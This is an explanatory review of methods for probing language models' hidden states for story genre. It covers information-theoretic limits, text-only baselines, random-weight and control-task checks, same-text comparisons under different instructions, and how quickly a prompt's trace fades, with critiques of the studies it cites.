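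So most of the benefit depended on having the tags in the context. Training with them did not give the model an equally varied set of story plans to use without writing one down. However, the study measured only outputs, and a model could represent many genres internally but still choose the same one each time.

The approach relies on much the same division as Higuchi's explanation, between choosing the labels and writing to them. In a further test, Springer and colleagues tuned models on SimpleStories subsets that covered 5, 14 or all 48 topics. With ordinary tuning, the variety of topics in the output closely followed the variety in the subset, but it depended much less on the subset when the models used tags.

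Such tags would also complicate a probing experiment. If a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper without naming a genre, and the model writes "TOPIC: space travel" before the story, a probe that finds science fiction in the later hidden states may be detecting those words. A researcher who saw only the story, with the tags removed, would not know the label had been there.

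## What do genre probes find when a model reads finished texts?

When a model reads finished text, probes can tell narrative from code or instructions almost perfectly, though individual words may account for much of this result. Those categories are text types, and story genres are harder to tell apart. Language models identify the genre of passages from novels far more often than chance, and more often than a classifier based on word counts. However, the best evidence for this comes from models that researchers fine-tuned or prompted to name the genre, not from probes on a fixed model.

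### The limit on re-reading

When a model with fixed weights re-reads a story, the requested genre $G$ can affect its hidden states $H$ only through the text $X$. This is why the best text classifier sets a ceiling on a probe's accuracy. A result called the data processing inequality gives the corresponding limit on information:

$$I(G;H) \le I(G;X)$$

The hidden states can't carry more information about the request than the words do. The proof expands the information that $X$ and $H$ together carry about $G$ in two ways:

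$$I(G;X) + I(G;H \mid X) = I(G;H) + I(G;X \mid H)$$

The text determines the hidden states, so they add no information about the request once the text is known, and $I(G;H \mid X)$ is 0. The last term can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

With the invented probabilities in the earlier lighthouse example, knowing which of the four kinds a story is provides 0.47 of the 1 bit needed to identify the request. If a text revealed nothing else about the request, no probe on re-read states could get its average loss on new stories below 0.53 bits, whatever the model or layer.

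Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different texts almost certainly lead to different final hidden states, so the exact states carry as much information as the text. If a probe beats a text-only baseline in re-reading, the model must therefore have put information from the text into a form that the probe could learn to use from a limited number of examples, rather than adding new information about the genre. This is still useful to know, because recognising a genre would involve the same kind of processing.

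The limit is looser when the label comes from someone who reads the story. If a reader always gives the same text the same label, the text determines the label, and the inequality allows a perfect score. A probe for text genre can therefore score higher than a probe for the requested genre on the same stories, especially if the writer sometimes ignored the request.

Two mistakes can make a re-reading experiment look better than it should. A model asked for a story may begin with "Here is a romance about a lighthouse keeper", and if the researcher leaves that sentence in, the text announces the request. And if one model fine-tuned on romance and another fine-tuned on science fiction each re-read their own stories, the genre also affects the hidden states through the weights, and the inequality no longer holds. (Nor does it hold for states recorded during writing, which the instruction can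 affect directly.)

### Text types in Mistral-7B

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues ran a re-reading experiment on text that a language model had written. They wrote 68 open-ended prompts, including a request for a tale about the inventor of a machine that predicts the future. Mistral-7B-Instruct suggested similar prompts, for a final list of 669, and then answered each one in at most 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo divided the answers into chunks, most of them about a paragraph long, and labelled each chunk as one of the five text types or as "other". Human reviewers removed the chunks they considered mislabelled.

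The paper reports a total of 3,914 chunks, 676 more than the sum of its class counts. Chunks labelled "other" may explain the difference, since the probes had no such class.

These labels describe the text rather than the request. GPT-4 Turbo labelled four paragraphs of the tale about the inventor as narrative and a fifth, which describes the machine's gears and pendulums, as explanatory, although the prompt had asked for a tale. If a probe had predicted "narrative" for the fifth paragraph, the prediction would have matched the request, but the researchers would have counted it as an error. The labels also don't distinguish science fiction from fantasy.

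The researchers then fed each chunk to Mistral-7B and averaged each layer's activations over the chunk. They trained various simple classifiers on 80% of these averages and tested them on the other 20%. The best macro F1 was 0.98, and scores rose with layer depth.

Their second dataset was the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a collection of web texts. They merged its fine-grained categories into eight, such as news report, opinion and personal blog. The best macro F1 was 0.71, far above the roughly 0.06 that a classifier would score by always answering "news report". The result is less certain for the rarest class, instructional texts, which make up only 214 of the 23,323 texts. About 43 of those would be in the test set, yet that class counts for an eighth of the macro F1.

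The 0.98 figure probably overstates how well the probes detect genre. Code is easy to tell from a story because it is full of brackets and semicolons, which stories rarely contain. Removing mislabelled chunks, rather than correcting their labels, may also have removed many of the borderline cases. The paper also doesn't mention keeping chunks from the same answer together when describing the split. Answers average about five chunks, and in a purely random split, a test chunk from a five-chunk answer would have at least one other chunk from that answer in the training set 99.8% of the time. As with the SimpleStories batches, a probe could then gain accuracy by recognising which answer a chunk came from.

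Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also mapped the chunks with a separate embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The clusters in the synthetic text partly matched the five labels, but the categories in CORE overlapped so much that its clusters were hard to distinguish. This overlap is consistent with the lower F1 on CORE and with CORE's larger number of classes.

### A network with random weights

As their main control, the researchers trained the same probes on activations from a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, using the same chunks and labels. The probes on the trained model did better on both datasets, and the researchers concluded that these probes rely on true representations instead of spurious correlations.

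*Modelling Trajectories: Interim Results*, a later post by the team on the forum LessWrong, gives a much more doubtful account. It reports that the gap between the trained and the random model was "surprisingly small", and that the probes seem to rely more on spurious correlations than on meaningful features. But it also says that the probes on the random model performed "much worse", which isn't entirely consistent with a small gap. The post reverses the paper's two F1 scores, giving 0.98 for CORE and 0.71 for the synthetic text. The paper's version is more likely to be right, because its discussion explains why CORE should be harder. The post also names Mistral-7B-Instruct as the model that read the text, while the paper names plain Mistral-7B.

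Probes on random networks also had some success in the topic and SimpleStories experiments. One reason is that even a random network gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed starting vector. Let $e_v$ be the vector for word $v$, and $f_v$ the share of the chunk's words that are $v$. Before the first layer, the average hidden state is $\bar h = \sum_v f_v\, e_v$, and a linear probe computes

$$w \cdot \bar h + b = \sum_v f_v\,(w \cdot e_v) + b$$

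This is a word-count classifier in which word $v$ has the weight $w \cdot e_v$. Suppose each vector has two entries, with $(1, 0)$ for "airlock", $(0, 1)$ for "locket" and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for "the". A probe with $w = (2, -2)$ gives "airlock" a weight of 2, "locket" a weight of −2 and "the" a weight of 0. In a real network the vectors have thousands of entries, and random vectors with that many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so the probe can set the weights of many words almost independently. Later layers of a random network scramble this information but don't destroy it.

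The same thing happens with probes for other properties. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, a LessWrong post about probes for harmful prompts, finds that probes can score highly even on a randomly initialised model, because the words in the prompts already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It concludes that the probe is often relying on superficial word cues.

So a high score on the random model suggests that the probe may be relying on individual words. A higher score on the trained model doesn't rule this out, because training gives related words similar vectors. A probe trained on stories containing "airlock" can then give "spacesuit" a sensible weight even if that word never appeared in those stories. In a random network, the vectors for the two words are unrelated. The probe would therefore score higher on the trained model even if that model only grouped words by meaning.

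### Random labels and familiar books

The paper calls its random network a "control task" and credits the idea to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control is different. They keep the trained model and change the labels, to find out how much a probe can learn by itself. In a task such as identifying parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag. As *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes it, every occurrence of the word then has that tag, whatever its context. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

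$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe flexible enough to memorise a random tag for every word has low selectivity, so its success on the real task is less impressive. Hewitt and Liang found that when predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Other researchers have found selectivity less reliable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That made it the least selective probe of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption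 that hidden states can't encode random labels, which control tasks rely on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's tag.

The method needs adjusting for genre, because a genre label belongs to a whole story. If every story got a random genre, nothing could predict the labels of new stories, and every probe would score about 50%. The random label has to belong to something that occurs in both the training and the test set, such as a book. One could give each novel a random genre, train a probe on some passages from each novel and test it on the rest. The probe could then succeed only by recognising the novels. If it scored 85% on these random genres and 90% on the real ones, most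 of its apparent skill at genre might come from telling books apart.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for a different confound, the position of a hidden state in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting a state will succeed, and transplants from early positions succeed more often. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probes detect more than position. All 50 main probes beat this second control.

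The more direct remedy is to test on new books, authors and topics, by the same rule that keeps all of a story's vectors on one side of the split. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) turns this into a measurement. The paper's probes judge whether answers to medical questions are correct. They train only on questions in textbook style, and the researchers calculate how far the score falls in another style $r$:

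$$\Delta_r = \text{AUROC}_{\text{textbook}} - \text{AUROC}_r$$

AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also calculates such drops for new medical specialties and for a new collection of questions. A genre study could report separate drops for new authors, new topics and new decades. A probe that loses most of its accuracy on new topics was mainly detecting topics.

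### How well do word counts identify genre?

None of these controls replaces a classifier trained on the words themselves. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) provide a good one for fiction in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*. They took 150 Project Gutenberg books for each of five genres (science fiction, detective and mystery stories, adventure stories, love stories, and westerns), using Library of Congress subject headings as labels. They drew five passages of about 500 words from each book, split the passages so that no author appears in more than one part, and used a third of them (1,250) for training.

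| Classifier | How it learned the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same genre | – | 20.0% |
| Word counts (logistic regression) | 1,250 passages | 52.8% |
| BERT | Fine-tuning on the same passages | 61.4% |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuning on the same passages | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning on the same passages | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | Ten examples in the prompt | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Ten examples in the prompt | 72.4% |
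| Mixtral 8x22B | Ten examples in the prompt | 38.0% |

Word counts identify the genre of a 500-word passage more than half the time, so a genre probe that only beats the 20% chance level shows very little. Word counts are still much less accurate than the best language models. Genre in fiction is evidently harder to identify from vocabulary than text type is when one of the types is code.

Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because every passage has its book's label, even a dinner scene from a space novel. Books that mix genres might have been harder still to classify, but Bamman and colleagues excluded any book with more than one of the five headings, such as a love story also catalogued as a western.

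Llama 3 8B outperformed word counts by 21 percentage points on the same passages, but part of that advantage could come from its larger vocabulary rather than from any representation of plot or premise. The word-count classifier was trained on only 1,250 passages and couldn't use words that didn't appear in them. Nearly all of those words would have appeared in Llama 3's earlier training data. A stronger text-only baseline would use word vectors learned from a large collection of text and ignore word order. If Llama 3 still did clearly better, its use of context would be the natural explanation.

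The result also isn't quite a probing result, because fine-tuning changed Llama 3 while training the classifier. The classifier used the model's final hidden state at the last word of the passage, and that state may contain information about genre that was much harder to extract before fine-tuning. A probing version of the experiment would keep Llama 3 frozen, train a linear probe on the same 1,250 passages, and check whether it scores above 52.8%.

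This objection applies less to the prompted models, because their weights didn't change. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were given only ten labelled examples and still far outperformed the word counts. They must already have been able to connect passages to genres, and their hidden states must have carried enough information to produce the right answer. But they were asked for the genre, and might not compute it in the same form when just reading a story.

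Combining several passages from a book makes its genre easier to identify. *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs* (2023) had GPT-3.5 label random passages from detective, fantasy, romance and science fiction novels, then gave each book its most common label. These labels were correct for 80% of the books, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.73. Earlier attempts to cluster novels by theme, without using genre labels, had reached a comparable score of 0.7, so a high score on whole novels may not require a large language model.

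### Thirty novels

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, asked what language models rely on when they recognise genre. They took 30 novels by 30 authors, six each of fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction, and cut them into sentences of 20 to 50 words. They fine-tuned several models to write the genre's name after a sentence. They withheld one novel per genre entirely, so that they could tell whether a model was recognising the genre or a familiar book.

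The two best models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, were right more than 70% of the time overall and roughly 50% of the time on the withheld novels, about 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. So even a single sentence contains some evidence of genre, but much of the models' success depended on having seen other sentences from the same novel.

The withheld set is a small sample of each genre, with 60 sentences per novel, and the score for horror is the score on one vampire story, *Carmilla*. Three of the five horror novels in the training set, including *Dracula*, also have vampires. A model could in principle pass the horror test by learning about vampires, though the larger models generally recognised horror less well than any other genre.

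Publication date is another confound. In the list of novels in Hicke and Mimno's preprint, all the historical fiction dates from 1845 to 1881, and all the mysteries date from 1887 or later. A classifier that recognised only the period of a sentence could separate these two genres perfectly, even in the withheld novels. Hicke and Mimno acknowledge the problem of period style but don't regard it as a flaw, because genres were more popular at some times than at others. However, a claim about what the model represents depends on whether it detected genre or only period.

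Remembering the book is a third way for a model to get the genre right. When Hicke and Mimno asked the untuned models who had written each test sentence, Llama-3 named the correct author for 42.06% and Flan-T5 for only 0.22%. Llama-3 could therefore have identified many of the genres by recognising the book. A probe on its hidden states might also rely on this. If a hidden state encodes that a sentence comes from *Dracula*, a probe can predict horror whether or not the model can recognise horror in general. Bamman and colleagues looked for memorisation in their experiments and found little sign of it, although they used a different test.

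Without fine-tuning, Flan-T5 chose the right genre from a list of five for 44.39% of the sentences, compared with 56.89% for Llama-3 and 20% for guessing. Memorisation is a poor explanation for Flan-T5's score. A model might have memorised a book and still fail to name its author, but Flan-T5 named so few authors that it probably used something in the sentences themselves. Hicke and Mimno conclude that both models have internal representations of genre that they can use without fine-tuning. The scores support this only in the weak sense that the models' internal states contain usable information about genre.

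To find out which features mattered, Hicke and Mimno altered the sentences and tested the fine-tuned models again on the withheld novels. Removing capital letters and punctuation barely affected genre recognition, and sometimes improved it. Masking proper nouns had a fairly small effect. Recognition dropped most when they shuffled the words or masked stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "she". On shuffled sentences, Flan-T5 did worse than a classifier based on word counts.

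This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model uses more than vocabulary, because Flan-T5 had been fine-tuned on ordinary sentences and then had to classify scrambled ones. Shuffling doesn't affect a word-count classifier, but it can lower a language model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to genre. A cleaner test would fine-tune a second model on shuffled sentences and compare its accuracy on them with the first model's accuracy on ordinary sentences. If the second model did nearly as well, word order would add little information about genre, even if the first model does badly on shuffled sentences.

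The effect of stop words is also hard to interpret, because they are so common that masking them removes a large part of the sentence. When Hicke and Mimno masked the same number of random words instead, accuracy fell further, by about 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5. Stop words therefore carry no special information as a group. Pronouns may be an exception, since they had the largest effect of any type of stop word on Flan-T5 and the word-count classifier, though not on Llama-3. This is possibly because pronouns reflect who tells the story and who is in it. A first-person horror novel, for example, uses "I" much more often than a historical saga.

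The models rarely labelled a sentence from another genre as science fiction. Science fiction also had the largest vocabulary of the five genres, with 11,369 different words, and Hicke and Mimno suggest that its specialised terms, such as those for spaceships, seldom appear elsewhere. The toy model with two word lists relied on this kind of telltale vocabulary, which would make science fiction easy to classify without understanding its premise.

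Finally, they compared how much attention Flan-T5 gave to each word of a sentence when the answer was the correct genre and when it was a wrong one. The words most associated with correct answers were mostly punctuation, stop words and fragments of words, with "the" at the top. Such words are a poor basis for a theory of genre, and a large attention weight doesn't prove that a word influenced the answer.

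In another test, Hicke and Mimno calculated an average hidden state for each word in each genre, to see whether the model represents a word such as "ship" differently in science fiction and historical fiction. Genres with more distinctive states weren't easier to classify. They infer that the way words are used may matter less for genre than for authorship. But with only five genres, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

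### Mentions of science fiction

A model can also have an internal direction that responds to the name of a genre. Researchers find such directions, called features, with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable subjects. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists one from GPT-2 described as "mentions of science fiction".

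The feature is active on about one token in 10,000. When active, it raises the scores of " fiction", " novels" and " novelist", which are words a critic or bookseller would use, along with some fragments that have no obvious connection. None of the ten words it promotes most would help continue a story about an orbital lighthouse. Judging by this list, the feature helps GPT-2 write about science fiction, but there is no sign that it helps GPT-2 write stories in the genre.

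Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of a second GPT-2 feature include "genre-related terms and discussions" and the narrower "mentions of film genres". The feature comes from near the start of the network, where few layers have added information from the rest of the text to the hidden state, so it probably responds to particular words.

Someone searching a model for a science fiction feature could easily pick one of these and misread the result. The feature might be active at the words "science fiction" in the instruction and inactive throughout the story. A probe can fail in the same way if its training texts include reviews, blurbs or title pages, because the genre's name would be the easiest clue to learn.

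To check whether a feature or probe detects a genre or only mentions of it, researchers can try it on a review that calls a novel science fiction and on a page of the novel that never uses the phrase. A detector of mentions would respond only to the review. GPT-2's feature may well fail this check, but Flan-T5 and Llama-3 passed a behavioural version of it when they named the genres of sentences from novels, since ordinary narration rarely names its own genre.

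## Can a probe detect the instruction apart from the story text?

While a model writes a story, a probe could pick up the requested genre from the words of the story so far or from the instruction, which is still in the context. In principle the instruction is always detectable separately, because different instructions lead to different hidden states even when the story text is identical. No published study appears to have tested, with genre instructions for stories, how much of that difference a simple probe can use or how far into the story it can do so. The nearest evidence, from other kinds of prompt, suggests that an instruction's trace fades as the text gets longer.

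### What the state adds to the text

The quantity in question is the conditional mutual information $I(G;H \mid X)$. It is the number of bits that the hidden state reveals about the request to someone who has already read the story:

$$I(G;H \mid X) = U(G \mid X) - U(G \mid X, H)$$

$U$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits (the usual symbol, $H$, already stands for the hidden state). In the invented lighthouse example, someone who knows only the kind of story has 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the request. The hidden state can add at most 0.53 bits of information if the text gives no other clues, and almost none if the text makes the request obvious.

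This quantity is 0 in re-reading. It can be positive only if the request affects the model through something other than the story, usually an instruction or label in the context, but possibly a steering vector or weights fine-tuned on one genre.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that, with an instruction in the context, the exact final state at the latest token almost certainly supplies all 0.53 bits, though rounding the model's numbers can break this guarantee. Someone who has the story and knows the two possible instructions could identify the one used by running the model on the story under each and checking which run reproduces the recorded state. But this method would work even if the states had nothing in common across stories that a probe could learn.

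### Before the first word

The simplest way to exclude the story text is to record the hidden state after the instruction but before the first word of the story. $X$ is then empty, so any information about the request in the hidden state must come from the instruction.

The probe might recognise only the genre's name. If every science fiction instruction in the training set contains the words "science fiction", a probe could score 100% by detecting them, and GPT-2's feature for mentions of science fiction might do the same. The test instructions should therefore describe the genre in words that the training instructions never used. A probe trained on "Write a romance about a baker" could be tested on "Write about a lighthouse keeper who falls for the woman who brings his supplies". Recording the state at a token that all the instructions share, such as the marker that opens the model's turn,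 also helps, because any information about genre there must have arrived through attention.

This test also needs a text-only baseline, this time a classifier that reads the instruction. Word vectors trained on a large collection of text place "falls for" near "romance", so a classifier that uses them might also classify the new wording correctly.

A probe that passed would show that the model's states group differently worded requests by genre, but not that the states predict the story the model will write. Testing that requires labels taken from what the model goes on to write. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used such labels in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They probed the states that eight open models (about 7 to 8 billion parameters each) computed from a prompt, and tried to predict properties of the whole response, including its length, the number of steps in a solution and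 the answer to a multiple-choice question.

In one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, the prompt gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked the model to continue it with one sentence that introduces a new animal. The probe, a small neural network, predicted which animal the model would introduce. Dong and colleagues kept the four most common animals for each model, balanced the classes, and excluded continuations that mentioned several animals or named one in the first two words. For both the instruction-tuned models and their base versions, the probes did clearly better than random guessing, which would score 25%. They also did better than chance on opening sentences from a different collection of stories.

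So the states contained information about a word that the model had not yet written. But random guessing is a weak baseline here. An opening sentence about a pond makes a frog more likely than a squirrel, and a classifier given only that sentence might learn this too. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined the animal, and the hidden state could not add any information about it. The hidden state could only make that information easier to extract, and we can't tell how much easier without a text-only baseline.

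Dong and colleagues also probed positions between the start of the response and the word just before the animal's name. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model starting with an overall plan, then concentrating on local wording, and returning to the plan as the context accumulates. A simpler possible explanation is that information from the prompt fades while the words of the sentence increasingly indicate the animal. After "a chatty", for example, a parrot is a better guess than a rabbit. A text-only baseline at each position would help to separate the two explanations, since its accuracy should also rise near the end if the words explain the probe's late improvement.

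The equivalent experiment for genre would prompt the model for a story about a lighthouse keeper without naming a genre, then use the model's internal states on the prompt to predict whether it will write science fiction or romance. This would test whether the model's choice of genre can be decoded before it starts writing. Cases where the model doesn't follow an explicit request, such as the space adventure it wrote when asked for a romance, could show whether a probe predicts the requested genre or the genre of the coming story.

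### Identical text under two instructions

Once the story is under way, comparing two ordinary runs doesn't isolate the instruction, because the texts differ too. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* first identifies components whose activity rises with how narrative a finished text is. The researchers then gave Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B paired requests for stories and explanations, and found that these components were more active when the models wrote stories. But Llama's stories scored an average of 4.05 out of 5 for agency, the prominence of characters who act and experience events, while its explanations averaged 1.78. The components may have been responding to the characters in the text, regardless of the request.

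A same-text comparison removes this ambiguity. The researcher gives the model the same story text twice, once after the science fiction instruction and once after the romance instruction, and records the states at the story tokens. Since $H = f(G, X)$ and $X$ is the same both times, any difference in the states comes from the instruction. The researcher repeats this for many texts, trains a probe on the labelled states, and tests it on new texts.

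In this design, a text-only baseline also has an accuracy of exactly 50%, so there is no need to train one. Every text appears once with each label, and a classifier that sees only the text must give the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once. If a probe scores 80% on new texts, the additional 30 points must come from the instruction.

These differences in the model's states may not come from genre, however. A longer genre name shifts the position of the text after it, and the probe might detect that shift. Using several wordings of different lengths for each genre would prevent this, and testing on new wordings would show whether the probe had learned more than the name. Comparing two requests for the same genre, such as "a romance" and "a love story", would also help. If their states differ as much as those for romance and science fiction, the size of the difference has little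 to do with genre.

It is also safer to test the probe on a neutral passage, such as the keeper climbing the stairs at dusk, than on one with an obvious genre. The model would rarely write a full-blown love story after a science fiction instruction, so its internal states might reflect the mismatch. A probe could then predict the instruction from the mismatch and the text's genre together. Even a perfect score on neutral passages would show little, because the toy model with two word lists would pass the same test.

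The closest existing experiment is in Xiang's *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026). Xiang wrote 20 base prompts and four variants of each: one with a single word changed, a paraphrase, a rewrite in the style of a news report, and a translation. Xiang placed each version before the same 16 Wikipedia passages, all at least 1,920 tokens long. A second set of experiments used pairs of prompts from public text collections.

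Xiang labels the news-style rewrite "genre", but the label refers to how the prompt is written. None of the variants asks for a story of a particular genre, and the passages aren't stories. The experiment is evidence about how long traces of a prompt last in general, rather than about genre.

### How quickly the trace fades

Xiang measured the difference between the two hidden states, averaged over the passages, at increasing distances from the prompt. Its size fell roughly as a power of the distance $t$ in tokens:

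$$\lVert \Delta(t) \rVert \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Beyond the first few layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7. With these values, the difference would shrink to between 5% and 10% of its starting size from token 16 to token 1,024, a 64-fold increase in position. The variation in the states due to the passages themselves stayed nearly constant, so the prompt's effect became increasingly hard to detect.

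As a hypothetical example, suppose that the states along the probe's direction form a bell curve for each instruction, with the two centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The best possible accuracy is then $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is 4 at token 16, the accuracy is 98%. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $d$ falls to 0.33 by token 1,024, and the accuracy falls to 57%. The exact states would still differ, but a single reading along this direction would identify the instruction only slightly more often than chance.

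Dilution is part of the explanation. If attention were spread evenly over the context, a 20-token prompt would receive half the attention after 20 tokens of text, 10% after 180 and 1% after 1,980. Later tokens can also pick up the prompt's influence indirectly, from earlier tokens that have absorbed some of it. Xiang calls this relay, and found that training suppresses it. Untrained networks of the same design lost the trace more slowly, with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The paper also proves an upper bound on the difference. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, but it is too loose to be informative for texts of the length tested.

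To check that dilution matters, Xiang artificially increased attention to the prompt as the text grew, and the decay stopped or reversed. A mild version of this adjustment made models follow their instructions better, but it also made them predict text slightly worse and echo the instruction. In a story, that echo would put the genre's name in the text.

Other research has found that a prompt's effect on a model's output fades. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that models follow a system prompt less closely after a few rounds of dialogue. Marklová and colleagues (2026) rescored a fixed text under different prompts and found that the prompt made less and less difference to the predictions. This same-text comparison of outputs could be done for genre with any model that reports the probability of each token.

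Some simpler measures of fading are less informative. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) tracks the distance between the current hidden state and the state at the prompt's last token. That distance reflects every new word in the text as well as any loss of the instruction. The paper also tracks the share of attention that goes to the prompt. Xiang argues that this share is a poor guide to the flow of information, because models often direct a lot of attention to the first token without taking any prompt-specific information from it.

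Xiang's rate of fading may not carry over to stories. The Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts, so the prompt was of little use in predicting them. A genre instruction stays relevant throughout a story, and a model may keep using it. Even when the instruction's trace at one token is small, later tokens can still attend to the instruction directly. But if the trace shrinks as the story goes on, a probe's accuracy could come from different sources at different points. Near the start, the text reveals little about genre and the instruction's trace is strong. By the last page, the text may reveal nearly everything about genre, so an equally high score would be almost no evidence that the probe had detected the instruction.

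### Directions that change over a conversation

A probe could also fail late in a text because the model now encodes the information in a different direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this with factuality rather than genre in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and trained a linear probe to tell from the model's internal state at the answer whether that answer was true. They then put the same questions and answers after various conversations. This is a same-text comparison in which the preceding conversation varies instead of the genre instruction.

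In the simplest case, the user says that today is opposite day and the model should give the opposite of every real answer. Two examples of reversed answers follow. The probe separated true from false answers much less well after the announcement, and after the examples it got them backwards, classifying false answers as true. The instruction alone therefore substantially changed later states, but the complete reversal came only after text that carried out the instruction. Genre instructions could work the same way, with a weak effect that grows once the story contains details typical of the genre, such as an airlock in science fiction.

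The probe might have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained new probes with opposite-day examples included, to find a direction that would hold up under that instruction. After certain conversations, these probes still classified answers the wrong way round on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but they stayed roughly stable on basic science questions. One of these conversations was about whether the model is conscious, and another led it to talk about chakras and finally describe itself as a god. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the internal states switched depending on which side was speaking.

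Stories had a much weaker effect than role-play. In two further conversations, the user asked for a science fiction story and the model's reply contained one. Factuality hardly shifted after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and shifted somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model's states adapt more when it has been playing a role than when it has been telling a plainly fictional story.

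A request for science fiction could still leave a substantial trace. The probe measured whether answers were true, and a model could keep science fiction and fact well separated while its states contained plenty of information about both. The request and the story were also both in the context, so the experiment could not separate their effects, and two stories are a small sample. A direction found just after the instruction may represent something different a thousand tokens later, so a genre probe has to be tested, and perhaps retrained, at each stage of the story.

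### When a probe beats the text

If the stories come from ordinary runs, the requested genre can be partly inferred from their words, so the probe should be compared with a text-only classifier given exactly the same part of the story. Suppose the text-only classifier identifies the requested genre for 92% of new stories, and a probe on states recorded during writing identifies it for 97%. The five-point difference would not by itself show that the probe had detected the instruction.

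First, the gap has to be larger than chance would easily produce. With 100 test stories, the gap is five stories. Even if the probe corrected five of the classifier's errors and made no new ones, two equally good methods would produce a result that lopsided, in favor of one or the other, one time in 16. With 1,000 test stories, the gap would be 50 stories, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

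The gap could be real even if the model's internal states hold no information about the instruction. The 92% came from one text classifier, and the best possible one might reach 97% or more. A capable language model could also turn a story's plot and tone into a form that makes genre easy to decode, even if it had never seen the instruction. To check, researchers can have the same model re-read the same stories after a neutral instruction, such as "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper", and train a new probe on those states. If the new probe also gets 97%, the whole gap comes from the model's reading of the text. If it gets 92%, the instruction is the likely source. If it gets 96%, the instruction would account for about one point.

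The baseline does give an upper limit on the instruction's contribution. With two equally common genres, a text classifier that is right 92% of the time leaves at most

$$-0.08 \log_2 0.08 - 0.92 \log_2 0.92 \approx 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty about the request, so $I(G;H \mid X)$ can't exceed 0.40 bits. There is no matching lower limit, because a better classifier could reduce the remaining uncertainty further.

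Comparing average accuracies also doesn't show where in the story the probe gains its advantage. Suppose the best text-only accuracy is 55% after the opening sentence and 95% by the last page, as in the earlier example. A probe that scored 97% in both places would be 42 percentage points ahead at the opening but only two ahead at the end, so the opening is a much better place to look for the instruction.

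Subtracting the text-only classifier's score from the probe's can even hide a trace of the instruction that exists. Suppose the text reveals the requested genre for 84% of stories and gives no clue for the other 16%, so that a text-only classifier scores 92%. Suppose also that the hidden state encodes the request only for the 16% without clues. A probe on the hidden state alone would get those right and guess half of the rest correctly, scoring 58%. That is 34 points below the text-only classifier, even though the probe detects the request in every story where the text gives no clue.

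Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this problem by giving the probe both sources at once. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the hidden state, and subtract the first score from the second. In the example, the combined probe would score 100%, a gain of eight points. When they measure performance by the probe's loss, the difference estimates

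$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to G \mid B) = U_{\mathcal V}(G \mid B) - U_{\mathcal V}(G \mid B, H)$$

where $U_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss that any probe of a chosen type $\mathcal V$, such as a linear one, can achieve. They call this usable information. Ordinary mutual information ignores how hard something is to extract, so by that measure an encrypted document says as much about its topic as the original does. Usable information can grow when a model does helpful work on a text, which makes it a better description of what probes measure. For the same reason, it can be positive in re-reading, where $I(G;H \mid X)$ is 0. Conditional probing therefore makes the comparison with the text fairer, but the check with a neutral instruction is still necessary.

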